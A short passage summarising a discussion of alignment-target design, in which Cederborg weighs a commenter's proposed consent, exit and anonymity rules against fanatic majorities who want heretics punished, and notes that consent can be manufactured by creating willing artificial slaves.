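Another commenter proposes a rule that would cover those beings. No outcome could include anyone who doesn't consent to being there, and suicide would always be possible. The commenter would also let people erase all knowledge of their existence from others' minds, so that nobody could wish them harm. Cederborg agrees that these rules would prevent some bad outcomes. But he points out that his fanatics want every heretic punished on principle, whether or not they know who the heretics are, and that neither rule gives Steve a say over preferences about him.

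The consent rule would still do more for the tortured beings than his own condition, since they could at least leave. But it would not prevent slavery if the majority created artificial people who wanted to be slaves. Those people would consent, and the 20 per cent would have to argue that such consent should not count.
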